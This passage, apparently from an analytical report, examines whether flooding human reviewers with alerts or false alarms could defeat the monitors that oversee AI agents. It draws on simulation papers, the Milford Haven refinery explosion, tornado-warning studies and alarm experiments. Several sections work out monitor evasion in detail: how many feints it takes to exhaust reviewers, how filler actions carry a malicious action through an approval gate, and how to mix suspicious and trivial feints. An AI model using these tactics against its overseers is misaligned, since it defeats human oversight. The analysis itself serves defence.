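The operator drops an unfinished inspection when the next alert arrives. The chance of finishing an inspection is e^(−βτ), where β is the average number of alerts per minute and τ is the number of minutes an inspection needs. This chance is 37% if an average of one new alert arrives in the time an inspection needs, and 14% if an average of two arrive. In both cases, the operator is busy all day but leaves most inspections unfinished.

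The defence that Huang and Zhu propose is to play down some alerts on purpose, for example by showing them in a pale colour and without a sound. The system highlights only one alert in every m, and the operator notices no others. That gives the operator the time between m arrivals for each inspection, and the chance of finishing becomes

e^(−βτ) × [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!].

The cost is that nobody inspects the other alerts at all. If two alerts arrive in the time an inspection needs, the formula gives these results:

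| Alerts highlighted | Chance that a highlighted alert gets enough time | Share of all alerts that get enough time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 20% |
| 1 in 3 | 68% | 23% |
| 1 in 4 | 86% | 21% |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 19% |

An operator who ignores two out of every three alerts completes more inspections than one who tries to inspect every alert. If the operator ignores more than that, the time saved on each inspection no longer makes up for the ignored alerts.

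Huang and Zhu measured risk as the long-run total of penalties for wrong decisions and unresolved alerts, minus rewards for correct decisions. In one of their two main settings, risk fell as the system highlighted fewer alerts, down to about one in four, and rose when it highlighted fewer than that. They call this the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention".

The benefit of playing down some alerts is not general enough to be called a law. In the other setting studied, the penalty for an unresolved alert was much larger than the reward for a correct decision, and the risk rose with every alert the system played down. The operator did best by looking at as many alerts as possible, however briefly. A company that fears one catastrophic action by an AI agent may be closer to this setting. The benefit also disappears when alerts arrive slowly. If only one alert arrives in the time an inspection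 needs, the share of alerts that get enough time stays at 37% when the system highlights every second alert and falls to 31% when it highlights every third.

Much of the benefit comes from the assumption that operators drop whatever they are doing when a new alert appears. If they instead finished each inspection before starting the next, and alerts could wait, they would get through half of the alerts when two arrive per inspection. That is more than twice the best figure in the table. Reviewers of AI agents can often work this way, because an alert about a finished session can sit in a queue. Huang and Zhu's model better fits alerts that page people in the middle of other work. It suggests that many such alerts could do damage through interruption alone, even if the team had enough time to handle them all.

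### What a flood costs the attacker

*RADAMS*, a second paper by Huang and Zhu (2021), makes the operator more realistic and gives the attacker a budget. Operators no longer turn to every new alert, but each alert that arrives during an inspection can add to their stress. Stress beyond a certain level makes them less efficient, an idea taken from the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological principle that people perform best under moderate pressure. Ten seconds of inspection at half efficiency count as five seconds of effective time. If the effective time is less than the alert needs, the operator leaves it unresolved.

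The defence is also more flexible. Whenever the operator starts on a new alert, a learning program decides whether to play down the next one, two or three alerts, or none. It bases the choice on the current alert's category and learns from the operator's results.

Huang and Zhu tested this on a simulated industrial plant, without real operators, where an alert arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average. The program cut the risk from $1,527 to $1,221, or 20%, for the most critical alerts about physical equipment, and by about 16% for the other three categories. The dollar amounts come from values that Huang and Zhu chose, such as a $300 penalty for each unresolved alert, so the percentages are more informative.

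As the penalty for an unresolved alert rose, the best policy played down fewer alerts after each less critical one, and eventually none, but it still played down three after each of the most critical alerts. The program helped most when operators were easily distracted. The saving fell from about $200 to about $50 for operators who could tolerate two new alerts during an inspection without losing efficiency.

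The attacker in the simulation pays 4 cents for each real attack and less for each feint. Faster flooding does more damage but costs more, which Huang and Zhu call the attacker's dilemma. In one experiment, they gave the attacker a budget of $270 for a 24-hour shift, enough for 6,750 real attacks, or one every 13 seconds. The same budget would buy a feint every 6.4 seconds if feints cost half as much as real attacks, or every 1.3 seconds if they cost a tenth as much.

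When a feint took half the resources of a real attack, the most damaging mix was about half feints and half real attacks. When it took a tenth, the damage kept rising as the share of feints rose. Playing down alerts no longer reduced the risk once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, so the defence failed against the largest floods of easily made feints, where a company would need it most.

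The simulated attacker also makes thousands of real attacks a day, unlike the likely attackers of an AI monitor. If someone hides a single harmful act among 1,000 alerts, 99.9% of the alerts are feints, far above the level at which the defence stopped working. A misaligned model has no budget that limits its feints, but capping the number of alerts that any one source can send to reviewers would have a similar effect.

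### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies similar ideas directly to AI agents. Turan, an independent researcher, studied approval gates, where an agent must wait for permission before taking a risky action. A monitor scores each proposed action from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor escalates it to a person, who approves or rejects it.

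Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. He judged that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. The 83 actions outside the safe group count as dangerous. The set is deliberately hard and includes 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or hostile ones, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

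The monitor did poorly on this set. To ensure that every dangerous action was reviewed, it had to escalate nearly every safe one too. Turan also set the penalty for letting a blockable action run at 50 times the penalty for a needless escalation. With these penalties, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, as long as the human reviewer never made a mistake.

Turan then dropped the assumption of a perfect reviewer and used this formula:

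Reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there. With this reviewer, escalating everything was no longer the safest policy:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
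|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions and let about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through. Escalating all 125 let about 47 through, because many of the extra 45 reviews used up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous action arrived.

This result depends on the order of the reviews. Even an exhausted reviewer in the simulation stops 20% of dangerous actions, while an action that the monitor doesn't escalate always goes ahead. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, escalating everything could never be worse than escalating less, because the extra reviews would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before a more suspicious case. At an approval gate, the reviewer often has to take actions as they come because the agent is waiting. Reviewers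 of finished sessions, like those in OpenAI's March arrangement, can choose the order.

Turan used the same formula to simulate a flood. The attacker places one malicious action behind a number of harmless filler actions. The reviewer has a capacity of 25, and the monitor escalates 88% of harmless actions, the rate that Turan measured at a low threshold. The arithmetic for 50 filler actions is:

- The monitor escalates 88% of 50, which gives the reviewer 44 harmless actions to check.
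- That is 19 more than the reviewer's capacity.
- Reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.62, so the malicious action has a 38% chance of approval.

Turan reports 40%, which matches the formula if the malicious action counts as the 45th review. The attack reaches its maximum success rate of 80% with a little over 70 filler actions.

Raising the monitor's threshold meant that the attack needed more filler actions, but did not prevent it. At the higher threshold, the monitor escalated only 26% of harmless actions, so 50 filler actions led to 13 reviews and the attack always failed. The attack began to work only after about 100 filler actions, and its success rate rose from 10% at 110 to 80% at about 250.

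The filler in this simulation is ordinary activity that nobody designed to look suspicious, so a higher threshold filters most of it out. But if the monitor escalated every feint at either threshold, 50 feints would produce 50 reviews, reliability would fall to 0.5, and the higher threshold would give no protection. The simulation also assumes that the monitor escalates the malicious action. A higher threshold makes that less certain, and an action that scores just below it would go ahead without review.

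Turan makes clear that the fatigue formula is an assumption, and the success rates follow directly from it. If each extra review reduced reliability by one percentage point instead of two, the attack with 50 filler actions would succeed about 20% of the time instead of 40%. Turan did not fit the formula to any data on people. The formula also omits breaks and second reviewers, and it assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes before fatigue sets in, which is too generous. Experiments with real security analysts are a better guide to the size of the effect.

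The labels reflect only Turan's judgment. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority label of the three matched Turan's 74% of the time. The set of actions is also small and much harder to review than an ordinary day's work, so the percentages in the table are not estimates of how many dangerous actions would get past a real company's reviewers.

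These doubts don't affect the queue calculation. When alerts exceed capacity, some wait or go unreviewed, however attentive the reviewers are. That part of the premise holds unless reviewers can pick out the real alerts. Overload plausibly also makes each review worse, but these models can't show by how much.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Industrial accidents provide evidence about real operators. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning, and lightning started a fire in one of them. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which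 breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

About five hours later, that unit caused the explosion. A valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not drain from, filled it, and escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off the refinery's waste gas. Those pipes could not handle liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source some 110 metres away.

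HSE found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that alarms arrived faster than the operators could respond. The system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informational, and it did not distinguish the safety-critical ones. As a result, the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

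This is good evidence that overload can keep trained people from noticing a serious problem. The operators had a strong reason to find the fault, since it threatened their own safety, and they had hours to find it. According to Human Factors 101, a later study commissioned by HSE concluded that similar alarm problems were widespread in industry.

We can't tell from the accident how much of the harm the alarms caused, because HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, and control screens that gave no overview of the process. The false valve reading could have misled the operators even if there had been few alarms. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down was a safe option that did not require the operators to find the right alarm among hundreds. A company whose reviewers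 are overwhelmed could similarly pause its AI agents until the reviewers catch up.

Consistent with this, HSE advised companies after the accident to limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and to make the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. It also advised them not to let the ultimate safety of a plant depend on an operator's response to an alarm. However, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and found that efforts to reduce alarms had been less successful than people expected, apparently because the reductions deprived operators of information.

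Milford Haven is weaker evidence about deliberate flooding. The storm had disturbed the plant, so many of the alarms were probably true, and the flood was closer to the surge of cheating in Vaid's networks than to a series of feints. An adversary could choose the timing and make harmless alarms resemble important ones, which might make a deliberate flood more effective than an accidental one of the same size. But an adversary may have to cause each alert separately, whereas a single disturbance in a refinery can set off many at once. The accident therefore does not show how many feints an adversary would need, or whether the operators would have realised the alarms were deliberate.

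## What tornado warnings show about false alarms and credibility

An adversary who can't cause enough alerts to overload a team might still make the team stop believing the monitor. The third premise is that a record of false alarms weakens the response to the next alert. Researchers have studied this most closely in people who receive tornado warnings in the United States. Most of those warnings are false, official records show which ones, and ignoring a true one can be fatal.

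### Breznitz's account and the official record

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the best-known account of this idea in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He argued that people who hear too many false alarms become complacent and stop protecting themselves. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect or the cry-wolf effect. According to Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, Breznitz also argued that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and may decide that their preparations were a waste.

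Weather agencies worry that false alarms reduce their credibility. When Hurricane Sandy approached the US coast in 2012, the National Weather Service, which issues the country's official weather warnings, urged anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a false alarm ratio of 74% over the five years to January 2014. The latest official evaluation, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), gives the service's current goal as a ratio of at most 71% and reports that it met its false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 budget years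 from 2011 to 2022. About seven in ten tornado warnings are therefore probably still false.

The service does not tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. People have to work it out from the weather they see and the news they hear, so two neighbours can form different views of how reliable the warnings are.

### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, a tornado should do more harm where false alarms have been common. The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) lists some of those other factors, including the tornado's intensity, how often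 tornadoes occurred in the area and how far in advance the warning came.

Simmons and Sutter estimated that deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of an area from the average). They found this effect across all the area sizes and time periods they used to calculate the local ratio, so it did not depend on a single definition. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio during those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%.

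Death counts don't rely on anyone's memory or honesty, but we can't tell from them whether the victims ignored a warning. Some may never have received it, and others may have believed it but had nowhere safe to go. Trainor and colleagues note that Simmons and Sutter called their own measure indirect.

Places with high false alarm ratios may also be dangerous for other reasons. Lim and colleagues point out that most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes, and they found very high false alarm ratios in the same region. A regression can separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of housing only as well as the data describe the housing. The finding is good evidence that false alarms and casualties are correlated, but weaker evidence that false alarms cause casualties.

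### What people did after 17 storms

Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of them real tornadoes. They telephoned households in the affected areas within about a month of each event and completed 804 interviews. They then compared each person's answer with the county's official false alarm ratio over the previous three years.

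People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. The published regression coefficients give the following changes for each ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio. The ranges come from the published standard errors and cover the effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| What people did, compared with doing nothing | Change in the odds | Range |
|---|---|---|
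| Took any protective action | 18% lower | 6% to 29% lower |
| Sought information or protected property | 24% lower | 5% to 38% lower |
| Took shelter | 39% lower | 22% to 52% lower |

Odds are the number of people who act divided by the number who don't. If half of a county's residents would act, the odds are 1 to 1. An 18% fall takes the odds to 0.82 to 1, so 45% would act. Among people who either shelter or do nothing, a 39% fall in the odds would reduce the share who shelter from 50% to 38%.

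These effects are sizeable, but other influences were larger. Having no family emergency plan cut the odds of taking any action by 54%, as much as adding nearly 40 points to the false alarm ratio would. Together, the factors in the regression explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether people acted.

Only 11% of the sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues called each number no more than four times, because they wanted to finish while memories were fresh. They also called only landlines. As a result, 66% of respondents were women and 31% were over 65, compared with 51% and 13% of the population in those counties.

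The 804 interviews also came from only 17 places. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so the study really compares 17 ratios, and any other difference between the places could have produced the pattern. A standard regression treats neighbours as independent, so the ranges in the table are too narrow if neighbours tend to behave alike. The published fit statistics imply that the main regression included only about 370 people, presumably because the rest had left some question unanswered. Trainor and colleagues described the result as the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urged readers to interpret it with significant caution.

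When people were asked how frequent false alarms were locally, on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, even though more than half of all tornado warnings were false in most of their areas. These ratings did not predict who took action, but the official false alarm ratio did. People seemed to respond to a local record of false alarms that they were unaware of.

This is possible, since people can learn from experience without being able to quantify it. Someone who has sat through several uneventful warnings may feel less urgency at the next one and still say false alarms are rare. But the result could also come from some other difference between the 17 places that correlates with the official ratio, such as how strong their tornadoes usually are.

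### A larger survey that found no effect

Lim and colleagues looked for the same effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. They asked whether people had taken physical action, such as collecting supplies or going to a safe part of the home, after receiving an alert about a past tornado. They matched the answers with five years of county records.

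The actual false alarm ratio made no detectable difference to what people reported doing. For each ten-point increase in the ratio, the odds of acting were about 6% higher in one pair of surveys and 3% higher in the other, and chance could easily explain both figures. The number of warnings a county had received made no detectable difference either.

Having too few respondents can also cause a study to miss an effect, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. The plausible range runs from 3% lower odds to 15% higher in the first pair of surveys, and from 6% lower to 13% higher in the second. The telephone survey's best estimate, an 18% fall, lies well outside both ranges. A fall of about 5% would come close to fitting all the data, so if the false-alarm effect is the same everywhere, it is probably much smaller than the figures from the 17 storms suggest.

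Respondents again underestimated how often warnings were false, putting the ratio at 39% on average when the true average for their counties was 87% to 88%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios. In these surveys, however, people's beliefs did predict their behaviour. Those who thought alerts were more accurate were more likely to have acted, but surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were also slightly more likely to have acted.

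Lim and colleagues could not explain this. Responding to warnings may itself lead people to report more false alarms. A person who carries two children down to a basement for nothing will remember that false alarm, whereas a person who ignored the warning may never learn that it was false.

The surveys also tested whether false alarms produce the feelings Breznitz described. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how often they felt various emotions during a tornado warning and after one turned out to be false. Relief rose by 1.63 points and gratitude by 1.38, while embarrassment rose by only 0.12 and anger did not change significantly. Most people seem to have been glad that no tornado came, and few seem to have felt foolish for believing one might.

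The surveys also have weaknesses. Respondents were recalling a tornado that might have happened long before, and the question covered warnings and also watches, which mean only that tornadoes are possible. The respondents were paid members of an online panel, which may not represent the region.

### Trust, intentions and other hazards

Before 2009, most researchers who looked for a false-alarm effect did not find one. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied how people respond to repeated hurricane evacuation orders and, according to Trainor and colleagues, found that earlier false alarms did not significantly affect whether people evacuated. Trainor and colleagues list similar findings for floods and hypothetical tornadoes.

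False alarms may affect credibility differently for hurricanes than for tornadoes. People can watch a hurricane on television for days, so if it turns away from the coast, they can see that the storm was real even though the evacuation proved unnecessary. A tornado warning may last less than an hour, and if nothing happens, residents often can't tell whether they narrowly escaped or were never in danger.

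Ripberger and colleagues (2015) studied whether false alarms affect behaviour by changing trust. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. This fits Breznitz's account, but the responses were hypothetical. Because missed tornadoes also lowered trust, a warning service can't protect its reputation simply by warning less often. Similarly, a company that raised its monitor's threshold to avoid false alarms could lose its reviewers' trust after the first serious miss.

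Other studies of tornadoes are similarly divided. Lim and colleagues cite Jauernic and Van den Broeke (2017), who found that undergraduates in Nebraska were less likely to seek shelter if they perceived more false alarms. Paul and colleagues (2015) found that frequent false alarms may have slowed the response in Joplin, Missouri, before the 2011 tornado. But Lindell and colleagues (2016) found only a very weak, statistically insignificant link between people's experience of false alarms and whether they expected to shelter immediately.

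Surveys can't easily show what causes what, because nobody controls how many false alarms a county gets. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoided this problem by running an experiment on decisions about winter weather. Lim and colleagues report that additional false alarms had a moderate effect, but lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance with warnings. The participants trusted and followed warnings more when the warnings included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

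The experiment is the best evidence here that false alarms can themselves reduce compliance. It also suggests that a warning service may lose credibility if false alarms become more common but gain little if they become rarer. The main doubt is how closely decisions in an experiment resemble those of people who think a tornado may be minutes away.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers have drawn opposite advice from these studies. Simmons told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms had merit. Lim and colleagues concluded that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it, because worries about a complacent public may be overblown.

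The studies conflict largely because they measure different things. Casualties depend on everything that happens between a warning and an injury, including whether people have a basement. Reported behaviour measures people's responses more directly but relies on memory. Stated intentions are the least reliable, because people may describe how they would like to behave. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, yet 44% agreed that it would make them more critical of those warnings. A person could consistently do both, by listening closely and then checking whether the danger was real, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. In a tornado, the minutes spent checking could be fatal even for someone who still believes the warnings.

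The surveys also covered different places. In the southeastern surveys, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If trust falls mostly as the false alarm ratio rises from, say, 40% to 70%, a survey of counties that average 87% would find little further decline. The telephone survey covered a wider part of the country, from Minnesota to New York, and could have detected a decline that was already over in the Southeast. This would explain the conflict, but nobody has tested it by asking the same questions in both regions.

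A county's false alarm ratio is also only a rough measure of what any one resident has experienced. The southeastern counties had received an average of about 12.6 warnings in five years. In a county with 12 warnings, a single tornado lowers the ratio from 100% to 92%, but a resident at the other end of the county may not have noticed the tornado. Such a noisy measure tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is, so the null result does not prove that false alarms are harmless.

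People's poor estimates of the false alarm ratio may be partly due to how the surveys asked about it. Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, and Lim and colleagues used similar wording. A resident who receives two or three warnings a year, all false, could truthfully answer that false alarms are infrequent, even though the local ratio is 100%.

Official work has not resolved this. Bewley and colleagues found that the government does not assess how its communication about tornado watches and warnings affects what the public does. They recommended that it start, and the agency agreed.

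On balance, the tornado evidence supports a false-alarm effect that is real in some circumstances but usually modest. The effect Breznitz describes can happen but does not always, since many people still respond to warnings in places where nearly all previous warnings have been false.

### How far a flood could raise the ratio

Even a modest effect could be useful to an adversary who can produce it cheaply. Suppose that the reviewers of an AI monitor's alerts responded to the false alarm ratio as strongly as the people in the telephone survey appeared to. The adversary would need to raise the ratio, and the effort this takes depends on where it starts. If F is the current ratio and G is the target, the number of false alerts to add is

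(G − F) ÷ (1 − G) × the current number of alerts.

For a rise of ten percentage points, this gives:

| Current false alarm ratio | Target | Extra false alerts for every 100 existing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 25 |
| 74% | 84% | 63 |
| 89% | 99% | 1,000 |

Monitors with the lowest false alarm ratios are the easiest to discredit with extra false alarms. If half of the seven or so moderate alerts that OpenAI's monitor raised each day were false, two more false alarms a day would lift its false alarm ratio from 50% to 61%. The monitor in the 100,000-action example already has a ratio of 99%, so doubling its alerts to about 2,000 a day with false alarms would raise the ratio by less than half a percentage point.

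The benefit to the adversary would be small in either case. If reviewers would otherwise respond properly to a real alert 90% of the time, an 18% fall in the odds would lower this to 88%. The 39% fall in the odds for sheltering would lower it to 85%. On these figures, overloading reviewers does far more damage than discrediting the monitor, since the flood of 200 half-hour alerts in the earlier example cut each alert's chance of review that day to 50%.

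That comparison leaves out the organisation's own decisions. Bewley and colleagues describe research suggesting that, after a series of deadly tornadoes in spring 2011, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms by warning only when they were more confident. False alarms became slightly less common, and more tornadoes struck without a warning. This happened because forecasters changed their practice, and it did not require the public to lose faith in warnings. A company that raises its monitor's threshold after months of false alerts could likewise miss more harmful acts, even if reviewers still take every alert seriously.

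### Close calls and unjustified alarms

The official false alarm ratio treats very different warnings as equally wrong. A warning counts as false if the sky stayed clear, but also if a tornado touched down just outside the warned area or shortly after the warning expired. It can also count as false because nobody could confirm whether there was a tornado.

Barnes and colleagues (2007) proposed a scale to replace this division into right and wrong. Events that struck with no warning are at one end, accurately warned events are in the middle, and warnings with no event are at the other end. Close calls fall between accurate warnings and completely false ones, so forecasters get some credit for warning of a storm that nearly produced a tornado.

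Many members of the public make a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. Some of them meant an honest mistake, such as a spotter misreading a cloud, but others thought the authorities were lying. The rest included 7% who thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% who said false alarms do not exist.

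An unjustified false alarm ought to damage credibility more than a justified one, because it shows people that the warning system can raise an alarm over nothing, while a justified one shows that the system detects dangerous conditions, even if they do not always lead to disaster. In the survey, though, people who defined false alarms as unjustified were neither more nor less likely to take protective action, once other factors were taken into account. It is unclear whether they thought false alarms were common, because a simple correlation and the regression pointed in opposite directions.

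In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned people across the state of an incoming ballistic missile. Mackie's briefing note reports that people looked for more information and watched how others reacted. Some became fatalistic, and some had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. A false alarm can therefore do serious harm, regardless of how it affects people's response to later warnings.

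AI monitors also produce both kinds of false alarm. The alert in OpenAI's "Access is denied" case was well justified, even though the agent ended up respecting the restriction. An alert would have little justification if the agent had merely read a file with an alarming name. If reviewers recorded both alerts simply as false, the monitor would look equally unreliable both times.

The distinction makes an alarm flood harder to plan. A feint takes up the most time when it looks seriously suspicious, but a reviewer who investigates it may decide the alert was justified. A feint that looks trivial makes the monitor seem unreliable, but the reviewer can dismiss it in a minute. An adversary who wants both to exhaust reviewers and to discredit the monitor would probably have to mix the two, or find behaviour that takes a long time to understand but turns out to have an entirely ordinary explanation.

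### Explaining a false alarm

If an unjustified false alarm does more damage than a justified one, an organisation may be able to limit the damage by explaining what happened. Mackie writes that when people understand why a false alarm occurred, they are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. Explanations afterwards can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms. Mackie recommends telling the public both what forecasters know about a threat and what they don't.

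A warning describes a risk, which can be real even if the event does not happen. Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house did not burn down. Warnings that state a probability make it clear in advance that the event may not happen, which may be why LeClerc and Joslyn's participants trusted them more.

The evidence that explaining false alarms helps maintain credibility is weaker than the advice suggests. Mackie's note is a two-page summary that cites no study for the claim, and it distinguishes a single false alarm from a long series. An explanation that convinces people once may sound like an excuse after many false alarms. US tornado warnings can't show whether explanations work, because the weather service does not routinely explain its false alarms.

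Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms. An organisation that explains its mistakes might earn similar trust. But the researchers acknowledge that perceiving fewer false alarms would also make people more trusting, so the finding does not show which comes first.

Explaining an AI monitor's false alert requires finding out why the agent behaved as it did, and reviewers have less time for that when there are many alerts. But an agent, unlike the weather, can trigger false alerts on purpose, and a good explanation that reveals this will lead reviewers to blame the agent instead of the monitor.

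## Whether trained reviewers respond to false alarms as the public does

A household may hear two or three tornado warnings a year. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, a security analyst sees three in 15 minutes, so a long record of false alarms can build up in days. The analyst also has to investigate and respond to each alert, whereas a resident can ignore a siren without explaining why. Investigating usually shows the analyst whether the alert was real, although an analyst who wrongly dismisses a real one may never find out. Frequent alerts could make analysts lose trust faster, but knowing the outcomes and having to respond could slow that loss.

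Unlike people who receive storm warnings, reviewers may also face an adversary. The adversary can choose when to cause a false alarm, and can make the eventual harmful act look like the false alarms that came before it.

### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. For someone overseeing AI agents, compliance is investigating an alert properly, and reliance is leaving unflagged activity alone. A simple theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance.

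Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

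Students with the false alarms still responded to 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% for students with the perfect alarm, but they were worse than the other groups at telling failures from normal readings. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

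If reviewers of AI agents reacted like this, false alarms would make them look harder at activity the monitor had not flagged, which an adversary would not want. But when agents produce millions of trajectories, reviewers could sample only a tiny part of the unflagged activity. The experiment also had only about eight people in each group, and it does not separate the effect of lost trust from that of workload, because the students who got false alarms heard 72 alarms instead of 40.

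### Matching the response to the alarm

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly as many alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

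Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 25% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, but it would miss every real event, whereas matching catches a quarter of them.

Reviewers who matched their response rate to the share of alerts that were real would be easy to manipulate. Raising the false alarm ratio from 50% to 60% would cut their response to real alerts from 50% to 40%, a much larger fall than the tornado surveys suggest. But they would respond to only 1% of the alerts from a monitor with a 99% false alarm ratio, so that monitor would be nearly useless even without an attack.

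Average response rates can also mislead. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, most or all of them students, in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm warned of faulty containers while the participants did arithmetic for another task. The researchers varied the false alarm ratio from 10% to 90% by changing how common faults were, and told participants how reliable the alarm was.

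In the first experiment, nobody could check an alarm before responding. Most individuals' response rates did not look like probability matching, although the average rates did. Of the 35 people for whom at least half the alarms were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of all their alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. In a team like this, whether a real alert got a response would depend heavily on who received it.

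The later experiments let participants check whether an alarm was true, at the cost of time for their other work. The results for people whose alarms were 90% false were:

| Conditions | Response when 90% of alarms were false |
|---|---|
| No way to check | Responded to about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| A check took about 8 seconds | Checked most alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more |
| A check took about 14 seconds | Still checked most alarms, though 1 person in 12 ignored over 80% |
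| Checks available, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms, and 3 people in 12 ignored over 90% |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check, and it partly returned when they had more to do. This experiment separates distrust from workload better than the others described here, because the alarm was equally unreliable in all four cases. People knew it was usually wrong, but most ignored it only when they couldn't check or were busy. However, the groups were small, and the extra task made little difference to people whose alarms were 70% false, who still mostly checked.

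Checking also took time. When at least half the alarms were false, people who could check them completed 19% fewer arithmetic orders than those who couldn't. An adversary who fails to discredit a monitor can therefore still waste its reviewers' time. The check in these experiments always gave the right answer, whereas a reviewer can read an AI agent's whole record and still be unsure what the agent was doing.

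### Air traffic controllers and airport screeners

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from working control centres. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

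An unanswered alert is weak evidence of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report on American controllers, found that most alerts received no response and many were very brief.

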